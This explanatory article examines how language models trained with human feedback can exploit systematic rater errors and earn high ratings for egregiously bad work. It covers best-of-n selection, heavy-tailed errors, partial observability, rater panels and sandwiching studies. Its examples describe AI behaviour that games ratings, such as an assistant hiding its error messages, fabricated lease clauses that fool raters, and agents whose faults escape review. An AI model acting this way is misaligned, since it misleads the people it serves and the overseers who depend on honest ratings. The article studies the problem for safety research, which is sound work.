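# How bad can a language model's output be and still earn high marks from human raters?

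## Human ratings, true quality and what counts as an egregious exploit

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Prediction alone makes a poor assistant, because the web text the model learns from is full of falsehoods and pages that don't answer questions. Developers therefore pay people, called raters, to judge the model's answers, and train the model towards the answers raters prefer. They also use similar judgements to compare finished models. Raters have limited time, skill and information, and they make mistakes. Some of these mistakes are systematic, and a model trained to get high ratings can learn to exploit them, earning good marks for poor work. How poor the work can get before raters notice is an open question in AI safety research.

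### How ratings become training

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the same three-stage process as the standard one.

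In the first stage, OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers that about 40 hired contractors had written to users' requests. The training used about 13,000 prompts.

In the second stage the contractors stopped writing and started judging. For each of some 33,000 prompts a contractor saw between four and nine answers and ranked them; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. A second network, the reward model, learned to give every answer a number so that winners score above losers. Training minimises this quantity, averaged over all pairs:

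loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Here x is the prompt, y_w the answer the rater preferred, y_l the other answer, and r the reward model's score. The function σ turns a difference in score into a probability. A difference of 0 means a prediction that raters will split evenly, a difference of 1 that 73% will prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a difference of 2 that 88% will. Only differences count, so adding ten to every score leaves the loss unchanged. Picking the less bad of two terrible answers therefore produces the same kind of data as picking the better of two excellent ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists a related weakness of pairwise comparison, that it may hide how strong a preference is.

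The third stage is reinforcement learning proper. The language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards whatever scored well. No person reads these answers as they come. Leaving aside an optional term that preserves older skills, the model learns to maximise

r(x, y) − β log( π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x) )

where π_old is the model after the first stage, π_new the model in training, and β a constant. The subtracted term is a penalty for drifting: it grows as an answer becomes likelier than it used to be. Ouyang and colleagues added it to limit overoptimisation, in which the score goes on rising after quality has stopped. But the penalty measures only distance from the old model. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is true, except through what raters happened to prefer.

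Developers repeat the second and third stages many times, with new comparisons on newer models. They also vary the recipe, for instance by having another language model (an AI judge) choose between answers, which is cheaper but may pass on the judge's biases. People still take part, though. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its paid workers, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the training material.

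### Three measures of the same answer

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that could all be called "reward". True quality, R*, is what the developer wants, such as a correct answer or a working program. Experts without a time limit can come close to establishing it, but they are too expensive to use for large-scale training. The human rating, R-human, is what individual people give under ordinary time pressure. The training reward, R-train, is the cheap automatic signal used to optimise the model, usually the output of a reward model. Because R-train imitates R-human, it has the raters' weaknesses as well as some of its own.

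An invented case shows the difference between human ratings, true quality and egregious exploits. A tenant uploads a thirty-page lease and asks whether she may leave early. Clause 14 lets tenants leave on two months' notice. Clause 31 withdraws that right after the first year, and she is in her second. A lawyer with an afternoon to read the lease would find both clauses, but the rater has only five minutes and could miss one.

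| Answer | True quality (R*) | Human rating (R-human) | Training reward (R-train) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Yes", fluent, with an exact quotation of clause 14 | Wrong | Approved | 2.1 |
| B: "No", clumsily worded, pointing to clause 31 | Right | Rejected | 0.4 |
| C: "Yes", very polished, quoting six clauses, one of them plainly not in the lease | Wrong | Rejected | 3.0 |

Answer A gets past the rater, who looks up clause 14, finds the quotation accurate and checks nothing else. Answer C gets past only the reward model, which has learned to treat quotations as a sign of a good answer. The rater looks for the odd clause it quotes, can't find it and rejects the answer.

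The difference between A and C determines what counts as evidence here. Wen and colleagues cite a summarising program whose developers trained it to maximise a word-overlap score. It earned a very high training reward for barely readable summaries, but any reader could see the problem. As Wen and colleagues argue, such failures do less harm because people can reject outputs they recognise as bad. These failures are also easier to produce, since training optimises R-train directly and affects R-human only through R-train.

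An answer like A is harder to catch, partly because the developer's measurements may look fine. OpenAI evaluated InstructGPT mainly by its contractors' preferences, which it also used to train the model. It told the contractors to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. That change may well help with falsehoods a rater can recognise, but it doesn't help a rater who never reached clause 31. With such raters, a model that has learned to write like A gets better ratings in both training and evaluation.

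The scheme also assumes that R* exists. This is a modest assumption for a lease or a computer program. But two patient, well-informed judges may disagree about a poem, or about advice on whether to forgive a brother, and then it is unclear what would make a rating mistaken.

### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Raters often disagree. The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed about 73% of the time, and the reward model predicted their choices about 72% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats RLHF as inferring a hidden reward from noisy preferences that differ between raters.

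Adding raters reduces noise of this kind. If each rater has an independent 30% chance of misjudging an answer, the majority verdict of eleven raters is wrong about 8% of the time, and more raters lower that figure further. But if the accurate quotation in answer A misleads 70% of raters, the majority of eleven is wrong about 92% of the time, and more raters make things worse. This second kind of error is systematic rather than random. It recurs in a predictable direction, so a reward model trained on many such ratings will learn it as well as it learns any other pattern.

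High agreement among raters is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of raters who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group. This shows that the model had not just learned the tastes of the 40 people in the first group, but the comparison could not reveal a mistake that most people make.

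*Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), lists limited attention, cognitive biases, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic human error. Wen and colleagues, drawing on earlier experiments, add that people take shortcuts and approve flawed answers that are assertive, long-winded or sycophantic (telling users what they want to hear).

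The institute's post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* explains why systematic errors can be a problem even when they are rare. Its setting is debate, a scheme in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Even if people answer wrongly on at most a small fraction ε of questions, it matters which questions are counted. ε may be tiny for the questions people normally meet, but debaters trained to win may steer towards strange questions, and people could get most of these wrong. The human error rate on ordinary questions is then almost no guide to the error rate on the questions that come up in debate.

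When a model is trained to earn high ratings, it learns to avoid the faults that raters catch but keeps the ones they miss. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI systems do safety research, optimisation pressure (the push in training towards whatever scores well) concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

### How bad, and how highly rated

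The most common measure of rater failure is the false positive rate, which Wen and colleagues define as the share of wrong outputs that people judge correct. (Their printed formula has R-train where the wording clearly means the human verdict.) It is easy to confuse with the approval rate and the overall error rate. If raters approve 108 of 120 right answers and 32 of 80 wrong ones, the approval rate is 140 out of 200, or 70%. The overall error rate is 44 out of 200, or 22%, because it also counts the 12 right answers they rejected. The false positive rate is 32 out of 80, or 40%.

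In all these figures, an output is either right or wrong, so approving a program that fails in one obscure case counts the same as approving one that does nothing at all. Measuring severity requires a graded standard of true quality. Severity is how low true quality can fall among outputs that raters still score highly, for example those given 6 or more on the seven-point scale that InstructGPT's raters used.

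An answer can be placed on two axes, true quality and human rating, as three answers about the lease show. The first gives the tenant the right advice but prints "clause 13" instead of "clause 31", and the rater misses this small flaw and awards full marks. The second is answer A, which is wrong on the main question but gets approved. A lawyer would correct it, though a hurried colleague might have made the same mistake. The third is a ten-page memorandum that quotes provisions that are not in the lease and tells the tenant to stop paying rent at once. The rater checks only the first two quotations, which happen to be genuine, and gives the top mark for thoroughness.

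Only the memorandum is egregious, meaning that a fully informed judge would call it clearly bad. Egregious work can still earn high marks because the rater sees less than the judge. The rater may see only two of forty quotations, or a report that the tests passed without the test log. If "clearly bad" meant clear to the rater, highly rated egregious work could hardly exist, since the rater would have marked it down. The line between the second and third cases is blurred, and two lawyers might draw it in different places.

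A rating exploit is a pattern in a model's outputs that raises ratings without raising true quality, whether or not the model intends it. A single bad memorandum with a good mark isn't enough to show an exploit, because the mark could be luck. Many exploits are mild, such as padding answers when raters prefer longer ones. An egregious exploit consistently earns high marks for clearly bad work.

### The question as researchers have posed it

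Concern about how severe these exploits could be predates most of the experiments. *Measuring and forecasting risks*, written for Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* (applications due by January 2022), asks whether small imperfections in a reward can lead to large losses in true reward, and whether more capable optimisers amplify them. In a new call for proposals in early 2025, Open Philanthropy asked about models that trick their raters: "How problematic is it?" The fuller text, now on the site of Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy was later renamed, excludes projects that only fool a reward model, because the humans must be the ones making the mistakes. It prefers, among other things, settings in which a model can produce "egregiously bad outputs that are still rated highly by human assessors".

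Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, also from 2025, compares the problem to a student taking tests written by a less intelligent teacher. The student may learn to give answers that earn high grades even when the student knows they are flawed. The formal version distinguishes a proxy reward R, such as the answers that fallible annotators judge correct, from an inaccessible true reward R*. (This R covers both R-human and R-train.) Anthropic grants that the difference may sometimes not matter for training. It becomes a problem when the model is sophisticated enough to predict R − R*, that is, where and in which direction its graders will err. To study that condition, Anthropic proposes testbeds with deliberately planted errors.

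The student in the story knows the answers are flawed, but a model can exploit a grader without knowing this. It can drift into the style of answer A because that style earned high ratings. A model that can predict the grader's errors can exploit more of them, because it doesn't have to find each one by chance.

UK AISI's agenda starts from the human raters. It assumes that an output's true quality could in theory be known, and that the model has more expertise on the task than its raters and any AI assistants helping them. The institute treats training such a model to produce outputs that are actually good as a mechanism design problem. The task is to arrange the raters' confidence, discussion and assistance so that weak judges together give a reliable signal. Both agendas are mainly about repair, and how much needs repairing depends on how large R − R* can become while the ratings stay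 high.

The false positive rate doesn't show how bad an output can be and still earn high marks. Two groups of raters could each approve 10% of the wrong outputs they see, with one group missing only minor errors such as misprinted clause numbers and the other missing only invented provisions. The groups would look equally reliable on ordinary outputs. A model trained hard on the first group's ratings would likely become careless about numbering, while one trained hard on the second group's may learn to fabricate provisions fluently and get top marks, because those raters miss that error.

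Frequency still matters, because a small flaw repeated over millions of answers adds up, and a terrible output that raters would praise does no harm if no model produces it. This is presumably why Coefficient Giving lists separate preferences for errors that are severely exploitable and errors that models actually exploit.

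## What theory says about how bad a highly rated output can be

Any human rating is the sum of two parts:

R-human = R* + error

A rater's error is the rating minus the output's true quality, so it is positive when the rater was too generous and negative when the rater was too harsh. A developer who selects for high ratings wants outputs with high true quality, but a large positive error can give a worse output the same rating. How bad the selected outputs are depends on how common large errors are and on which outputs get the positive ones.

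### Choosing the best of n

The simplest kind of optimisation pressure is best-of-n, which means generating n outputs for the same prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are bad in a way that earns top marks, and no other output scores as high. The chance that n independent draws include none of these bad outputs is 0.99^n, so best-of-n selects a bad output with probability 1 − 0.99^n. This is 1% for n = 1, about 10% for n = 10, 63% for n = 100 and 99% for n = 500.

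The best ordinary output also improves as n grows, so the average quality of the chosen output rises before it falls. If the true qualities of ordinary outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and raters judge them perfectly, the best of n ordinary outputs has an average quality of n/(n + 1). If the overrated 1% have quality 0 but are rated 1, the chosen output has an average quality of 0.99^n × n/(n + 1). The last column of the table instead assumes that the undeserved top marks go to a random 1% of outputs, whatever their quality.

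| Candidates (n) | Chance that an overrated one is among them | Average rating of the chosen output | Average true quality if overrated outputs are worthless | Average true quality if overrated outputs are typical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.996 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| 500 | 99% | above 0.999 | 0.007 | 0.50 |

These raters are exactly right about 99 outputs in 100, which is excellent by ordinary standards. But if the overrated outputs are worthless, quality peaks at nine or ten candidates and then falls sharply, while the average rating keeps rising. A developer who saw only the ratings could not find the peak or tell which of the last two columns applied.

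The collapse is this complete only because good work never earns the top mark, though on a real scale it usually can. Suppose 4% of outputs are good and get top marks, and another 1% are bad and also get top marks. If best-of-n breaks ties at random, its chance of choosing a bad output approaches 20% as n grows. Under strong selection, that chance depends on the proportion of bad outputs among those with the highest rating.

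Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a more general result. They compare the chosen output with the best that a good method could have achieved, and call the shortfall regret. They write ε² for the average squared error of the scores, measured over the outputs the model ordinarily produces. With scores between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret of best-of-n is at most

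C/n + √(n × ε²)

where C is larger the more rarely the model produces the outputs one hopes to find. If one output in twenty is good enough, C is about 20. The term C/n shrinks because more candidates give more chances of a good output, and √(n × ε²) grows because they also give more chances of an overrated one. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the regret really does grow like this, so the problem isn't just a loose bound. In the table ε² is 0.01, because 1% of the outputs have an error of 1. By n = 100 the term √(n × ε²) has reached 1, which is the entire scale. A low average error therefore puts no useful limit on the loss under strong selection. Huang and colleagues write about reward models, but the proof works for any score, including one from a person.

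How developers measure success also matters. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal for win rate, which is how often an output beats a comparison output. Best-of-n remains open to exploitation when n is too large. Win rate also doesn't measure how badly an output loses, so a narrow loss counts the same as a disastrous one.

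Both papers propose methods in which the selection pressure stops growing with n. A crude version is to pick at random from the best-rated tenth of outputs instead of taking the top-rated one. In the example with worthless overrated outputs, 10% of that group is worthless, compared with 1% without any selection. The rest have an average quality of about 0.95, so the overall average stays near 0.86 for any large number of candidates. Huang and colleagues prove that some loss is unavoidable in the worst case for any method that relies on the same faulty scores.

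### Heavy-tailed errors

RLHF uses a penalty to keep the trained model close to the model it started from. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask whether this penalty protects quality when the reward contains errors. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They find that it depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

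A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Stock market returns are an example. A bell curve is light-tailed because values quickly become rare far from its centre.

Suppose the error in a rating is independent of the output's true quality, and selection keeps only outputs that score above some threshold. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, then as the threshold rises, the average quality of the kept outputs returns to the average of all outputs. This happens because extreme scores almost always come from extreme errors, which carry no information about quality. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the kept outputs instead rises without limit. Rating errors of the same average size can therefore be harmless or wipe out all the benefit of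 selection, depending on their tail.

The penalty doesn't solve the problem when errors have heavy tails. If a model's errors exceed t with probability 1/t³, shifting its behaviour so that 1% of its outputs are drawn from those with errors above 1,000 raises the average score by at least about 10. The penalty, which is the average logarithm of how much likelier the outputs have become, is about 0.15 before multiplication by the constant β. If instead one output in 100,000 is drawn from those with errors above a million, the score still rises by at least about 10, but the penalty falls to 0.0003. By going further into the tail, the model can raise its score as much as before with almost no penalty, and its average quality hardly changes. This doesn't work with light tails. If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t), the penalty would stay close to 10 in both cases.

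This is less alarming for human ratings than for automatic rewards, because human ratings usually have a ceiling, such as the top of a seven-point scale. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the problem. A reward model's scores may have no ceiling. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models and found that one had light-tailed scores on random text. The other's scores looked light-tailed on text from a language model, but the result on random text was ambiguous. Even with a ceiling, errors can still pile up at the top mark, and how bad top-rated outputs are then depends on the mix of outputs that receive that mark, as it depends on the tail when there is no ceiling.

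### Looking good at the expense of being good

In the catastrophe that *Catastrophic Goodhart* describes, quality falls back to the average but not below it. The same limit applies whenever rating errors are independent of quality, because a better output then needs less help from error than a worse one to reach any given rating. Selection for ratings can therefore never favour the worse output. At most it can stop favouring the better one, as in the last column of the table, where average quality ends at 0.50 after 500 candidates. A model that gives egregiously bad answers 2% of the time would do so at most 2% of the time after this kind of selection.

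Selecting for high ratings makes outputs worse only if the rating errors favour bad outputs. That requires a feature that raises the rating and either lowers true quality or tends to appear with something that does. The fabricated quotations in a memorandum about a lease are such a feature, because they persuade the rater and mislead the tenant. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this dependence between error and quality explains why earlier experiments with reward models found that quality fell under heavy optimisation, although the reward models they tested looked light-tailed.

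Even unbiased raters can give their highest ratings to mediocre outputs. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Raters judge outputs exactly if their quality is more than one standard deviation from the mean. For the rest, the raters' errors average zero but have a standard deviation of 2. The highest ratings then go almost entirely to middling outputs that got lucky. However strong the selection for high ratings, the average quality of the selected outputs levels off. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it works out at 1. The selected outputs are mediocre rather than egregious because only middling outputs can be overrated.

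Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe conditions under which an AI system can make outcomes worse for a person without limit. In their model, the person cares about several attributes of the world, but the system's objective includes only some of them. All the attributes depend on limited resources, so raising one eventually means lowering another. Because the system gains nothing from the omitted attributes, it reduces them as far as it can to raise the included ones.

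One of their examples is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The designers want to maximise the sum of the four, but the squares of the four may not add up to more than 100. The best possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5. If the system optimises only revenue and engagement, those two rise to about 7.1 each and the other two drop to 0. The measured objective then rises from 10 to 14.1, while the true total falls from 20 to 14.1.

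Here the damage stops at 14.1 because pushing diversity and well-being below zero would free no more resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if lowering an omitted attribute keeps freeing resources, and the attribute can fall far enough, optimisation eventually drives true utility below any given level. Roughly, they require that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. So how bad the outcome gets depends on how low the neglected attributes can go, as well as on how many there are.

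It isn't obvious how often this trade-off applies to written answers. Space is limited, so a sentence that reassures the tenant can take the place of a warning about clause 31. An invented clause can also support an argument more neatly than any real one. But many good qualities don't compete. Correct spelling doesn't make an answer less accurate, and if the rater can check a sum, getting it right is usually the easiest way to make it look right. Whether training for ratings produces egregious outputs depends a great deal on which tasks have the trade-off, and we can't determine that from theory.

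True utility improves at each step if the person regularly replaces the objective with one that covers the attributes that matter most at that moment, and if the system neither wastes resources nor changes things too quickly. Developers do something a little like this when they collect new ratings for each new model. But the theorem assumes that the person can see the whole state of the world, including everything the objective left out.

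### Raters who see only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who see only some trace, such as a log file, of the steps an AI system carries out. The rater forms a belief about what probably happened and rates the work accordingly. The paper assumes the rater is otherwise close to ideal, with stable preferences and no bias, only some random noise. Lang and colleagues call this assumption optimistic, since real raters have other weaknesses too.

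RLHF trains the system towards whatever the rater believes went well. Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error of a piece of work as how far its believed value exceeds its actual value, and the underestimation error as how far it falls short. *Deceptive inflation* occurs when a system causes more overestimation than an optimal system would, and looks better as a result. *Overjustification* occurs when a system reduces underestimation in a way that makes the work itself worse. For example, a doctoral student overjustifies by spending all of a weekly hour with a supervisor on last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

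Lang and colleagues prove that if the best-looking system isn't truly optimal, and the truly optimal system isn't among the best-looking ones, then the best-looking system must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Believed value minus actual value equals overestimation minus underestimation. The best-looking system has a higher believed value and a lower actual value than the truly optimal one, so this difference is larger for the best-looking system. That system must therefore have more overestimation, which counts as deceptive inflation even without an intention to deceive, or less underestimation, which is overjustification, or both.

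Lang and colleagues' main example is an assistant that installs software and can suppress its own error messages. To illustrate the incentive with invented values, suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 (because nobody will repair it) and no attempt 0, and half of all attempts succeed. Installing with errors visible is then worth 0.5 on average, and installing with errors suppressed is worth 0. When the log is blank, the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried, so the rater values a blank log at −1.2. Suppressing errors earns an average rating of 2.4, against 0.5 for leaving them visible. For suppression to earn the lower rating, the rater would have to believe that more than five in six blank logs conceal a failure. In small simulations with an artificial rater, the assistant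 stopped hiding errors at exactly the level of suspicion Lang and colleagues had calculated.

Two outputs that look identical to a rater get the same rating, so a highly rated output can be as bad as the worst output that looks the same. If the rater sees only the line "all tests passed", that could be a program that does nothing. This worst case doesn't predict how bad highly rated outputs will be, because ratings are the same for all outputs that look alike and so don't push a system towards the worst of them. Something else has to favour the bad version, for instance that it is easier to produce or that it succeeds in looking good more often.

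Developers could in principle correct for what raters can't see. When Lang and colleagues built the artificial rater's beliefs into the training method, the system learned the best behaviour in three of four test cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. In the fourth, the ratings fit several sets of preferences, and more ratings of the same kind could not have shown which set was right. Such ambiguity can allow unlimited losses. The correction also requires knowing what each rater believes about the part they can't see, and nobody knows this precisely for real people.

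### Errors on a small fraction of questions

Another approach is to assume only that rater errors are rare, whatever their cause. For example, UK AISI assumes in its post on debate that people wrongly answer at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ. These errors can be systematic to any degree.

The error rate ε holds only for a particular distribution, μ. If training makes no question more than k times as common as it was under μ, the error rate can rise to at most k × ε. With ε at 1%, a tenfold increase allows an error rate of up to 10%, and a hundredfold increase allows people to be wrong every time. The same rule applies to best-of-n, since choosing among n outputs makes no output more than n times as likely as before. With 500 candidates, the chance of a bad choice stays below 5% if at most one output in 10,000 is bad and overrated. Reinforcement learning has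 no such firm limit, because its penalty restrains the average change, not the largest one.

UK AISI notes that developers may not know the distribution of questions people naturally receive, but they can always sample the questions that trained systems choose. A measurement of ε on those questions applies only to the current systems, because further training on the same people's answers can shift the questions again.

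Measuring ε also requires correct answers to compare with. In the discussion below the post, a reader asked where these would come from, since people want help most on questions whose answers they don't have. Someone replied that for some questions a team with more expertise and time can supply better answers, which gives "some purchase on ε" if one also knows μ, which is also hard to know. The same person suggested raising the tolerated ε until the method stops making progress on useful work, then reducing it a little. This would set ε near the highest value at which the method is still useful, rather than by how often people are actually wrong.

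The same reader saw a problem with any fixed fraction, because the answers relevant to a particular question may be such a tiny share of all possible answers that every one of them could be wrong without breaking the assumption. Even if ε were known exactly, it would measure frequency, not severity.

### What is left after review

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* predicts that errors in research done by AI agents will become concentrated among those that reviewers tend to miss. Invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose that of 1,000 outputs, 90 have a conspicuous fault that reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 10 have an obscure fault that they catch 10% of the time. Each round of training reduces each kind of faulty output in proportion to how often reviewers catch it.

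| | Conspicuous faults | Obscure faults | Share of all faults that reviewers catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90 | 10 | 82% |
| After one round | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| After two rounds | 0.9 | 8.1 | 18% |

The outputs have improved, since 9 in 1,000 are now faulty instead of 100. But a developer who measured the reviewers at the start and still relies on the 82% figure will be far too confident about what remains. Concentration alone makes review less informative, without adding any bad outputs.

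Quality gets worse only if training also creates obscure faults. This can happen when there is a trade-off between looking good and being good, so that the faulty version earns a higher rating than the sound one. The paper also gives reasons to expect obscure errors from AI agents. They may make mistakes that reviewers don't look for because no person would make them, such as giving a file a name that reveals to the model being tested that it is in a test for scheming. They may rely on arguments that people can't follow, and they can produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry. The paper accepts that many errors of current systems are still fairly easy to catch, and it warns mainly about harder tasks that people will hand over later.

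In most fields, later experiments or failures in use expose mistakes that reviewers missed, which limits the damage. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that safety research on very powerful systems can't count on this, because the failure that exposes a mistake might be the catastrophe the research was supposed to prevent. This argument is about the consequences of missed errors, and it doesn't imply that they are common or that they are severe by the usual standards of research.

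### The objection from noisy labels

Neural networks can tolerate a lot of bad training data. A network can learn to recognise handwritten digits quite well even if its training data contain twenty random labels for every correct one. One might therefore expect a few mistaken ratings to make a language model only slightly worse.

The network can still learn to identify the digits because the wrong labels are spread out. Twenty random labels give each of the ten digits about two, and the one correct label brings the right digit to about three. A network that learns these proportions will still pick the right answer. If the same people had labelled every carelessly written 4 as a 9, the network would have learned to classify those 4s as 9s, and more data would have made it more confident. Rating mistakes that recur in a predictable direction have the same effect.

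People also use the finished networks differently. A digit recogniser's accuracy is an average over ordinary digits, so a mistake on one image in a hundred lowers accuracy by one percentage point. When a reward model guides training, the language model moves towards the outputs that score highest, so a mistake about one output in a hundred can decide most of the outcome, as it did with 500 candidates. The equivalent for a digit recogniser would be to search for the images with the highest confidence scores and use only those.

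The objection has some merit, though. A language model learns a great deal about accuracy and honesty from the text it is first trained on. If ratings are nearly always fair, it might then learn to give accurate answers in general and never learn the exceptions. A reward model trained on limited data may also miss a rare and complicated rating mistake, in which case training can't exploit it. But many rating mistakes are simple, such as favouring confident answers, and a model trained on most of the internet has presumably learned something about how people make mistakes. Whether a model learns to give good answers or to exploit rating mistakes depends on details of training that none of these theorems cover. The theorems about ideal optimisation describe where training would end up, and RLHF usually stops well short of that point.

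### Pooling raters who make the same mistakes

If one rater can be fooled, several raters may do better. How much better depends on how far their errors coincide, which Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out for panels whose scores are averaged. Let each of J raters have errors with variance σ², and let ρ be the average correlation between the errors of two raters. The variance of the panel's error is

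σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

If raters' errors are independent (ρ = 0), averaging four ratings cuts the error variance to a quarter of a single rater's. If the errors are correlated at ρ = 0.5, the variance falls only to 62.5%, the same as with 1.6 independent raters. A hundred such raters are equivalent to 1.98 independent ones, and adding more never raises the equivalent above 2.

Afrin and Shihab then add the effect of choosing the highest-rated of n outputs. If large errors are about as rare as on a bell curve, the chosen output's rating overstates its quality by at most √(2v × ln n) on average, where v is the variance of the panel's error. Any constant generosity towards all outputs adds to this overstatement but doesn't affect which output is chosen. Suppose one rater's errors have a standard deviation of one point on the rating scale, and there are 500 candidates. The limit is about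 3.5 points for a single rater, 1.8 points for four independent raters and 2.8 points for four raters whose errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5. These limits grow slowly with n only because the calculation excludes heavy tails, including cases where all the raters overrate the same group of bad outputs and place them at the top of the scale.

Disagreement within a panel is a poor warning sign. Afrin and Shihab show that it measures only the part of the errors that raters don't share, which averaging reduces anyway. If ρ rises while each rater stays as accurate as before, the panel's average becomes less reliable but its members agree more. In the extreme case, they all give the same wrong rating.

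In the paper's tests, four automatic judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones. On a set of mathematics problems, a panel of five judges choosing among candidate answers picked a correct one about three percentage points more often than single judges did, and none of the more elaborate weightings clearly beat a plain average. Afrin and Shihab used no human raters, so the figure of 1.5 doesn't carry over to people, though the formula still applies. People who work from the same instructions under the same time limit probably make substantially correlated errors, so five hurried readers of a lease may all miss clause 31 for the same reason.

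More ratings from the same panel can't reveal an error that every rater shares. Suppose every rater overvalues answers with many quotations by one point. Their scores are then the same as if those answers were one point better, so no analysis of the scores can tell the two cases apart. Afrin and Shihab conclude that finding such an error requires an outside measure of quality or further assumptions about the raters. The outside measure may be wrong too, and its random mistakes will look like an error shared by the whole panel. Two outside measures, such as an exact test of the answer and a separate judge's opinion, solve this in theory if their mistakes are unrelated.

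## How to measure the severity of a rating exploit

Ratings alone can't reveal an error that every rater shares, so measuring severity takes a second judgement of each output by someone in a position to know better. The whole measurement has five steps:

1. Choose tasks where someone can establish true quality. For questions about leases, that could be a lawyer with an afternoon for each one.
2. Generate outputs under a stated optimisation pressure, for example by keeping the best of 64 answers according to a reward model. Generate others from the same model without any selection, for comparison.
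3. Have ordinary raters score all the outputs blind, without knowing which ones went through selection.
4. Have better-informed judges grade how bad each output is, without seeing the ratings.
5. Report true quality separately at each level of rating.

Wen and colleagues determined true quality in two ways. For questions about long stories, they relied on three to five readers who had worked without a time limit. For programming problems, they used an average of 34 tests per problem and counted a program as correct only if it passed all of them. A study of severity could use the same tests to distinguish a program that fails one test from a program that fails all of them. The number of failed tests would measure severity only roughly, because a program that fails a single test might still delete a customer's records.

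The optimisation pressure matters because quality can rise at first and then collapse as selection gets stronger, so two studies of the same model could correctly reach opposite conclusions if they applied different amounts of pressure. Blind rating matters because people may look harder at an output if they expect a trick. Wen and colleagues didn't tell raters whether an output came from the model before or after training. They also never showed a rater the same question twice, since it might be easier the second time.

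Judges and raters also have to answer the same question. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested AI judges that look for errors in answers drawn from source documents. The reference labels recorded only whether an answer repeated one particular false claim. Human reviewers checked 25 answers that a judge had flagged but that were labeled as avoiding the claim. The judge had found some other real error in 22 of them, the label was wrong in two, and one was unclear. Researchers who relied only on the labels would have counted all 25 as the judge's mistakes.

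### Sandwiching

Researchers can only count mistakes they are able to recognise, so they study raters on tasks that somebody else can judge reliably, even though the worry is mostly about tasks that nobody can. The usual design is sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) made a first attempt at it in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*.

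In this design, the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. Bowman and colleagues give the example of medical advice. A language model was trained on more medical research than any clinician could read, along with a great deal of nonsense from the web. People without medical training try to get reliable advice from it, but they can't ask a clinician or consult the medical literature. Clinicians take part only at the end, when they judge the result.

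Bowman and colleagues want to use sandwiching to test methods of supervising AI systems. If a method fails, the researchers should report how harmful its failures are likely to be as well as how often they happen. A study of rating exploits can use the same three parties (the model, non-experts and experts) and ask the non-experts to rate the model's outputs. It can then look for outputs that the non-experts rate highly and the experts condemn.

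For their own trial, Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by using multiple-choice questions with known answers, which removed the need for live experts. Participants could chat with an AI assistant before answering. On exam questions from specialised subjects, they got 57% right alone and 75% with the assistant, while the model got at most 66% by itself. On questions about stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read, with only five minutes allowed, they got 49% alone and 77% with help. The participants' most confident answers are more relevant to rating exploits. Of all the answers that assisted participants gave with the highest possible confidence, 19% were wrong on the exam questions and 12% on the story questions. Neither figure measures severity, because a multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong.

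Bowman and colleagues left out two of their ten participants, who scored 84% and 89% without help, too high to count as non-experts. This makes sense for testing a method of supervision, though they acknowledge that it biases the sample. A study of rating exploits has more reason to keep such people, because without the sharpest raters, the sample might be easier to fool than a real workforce.

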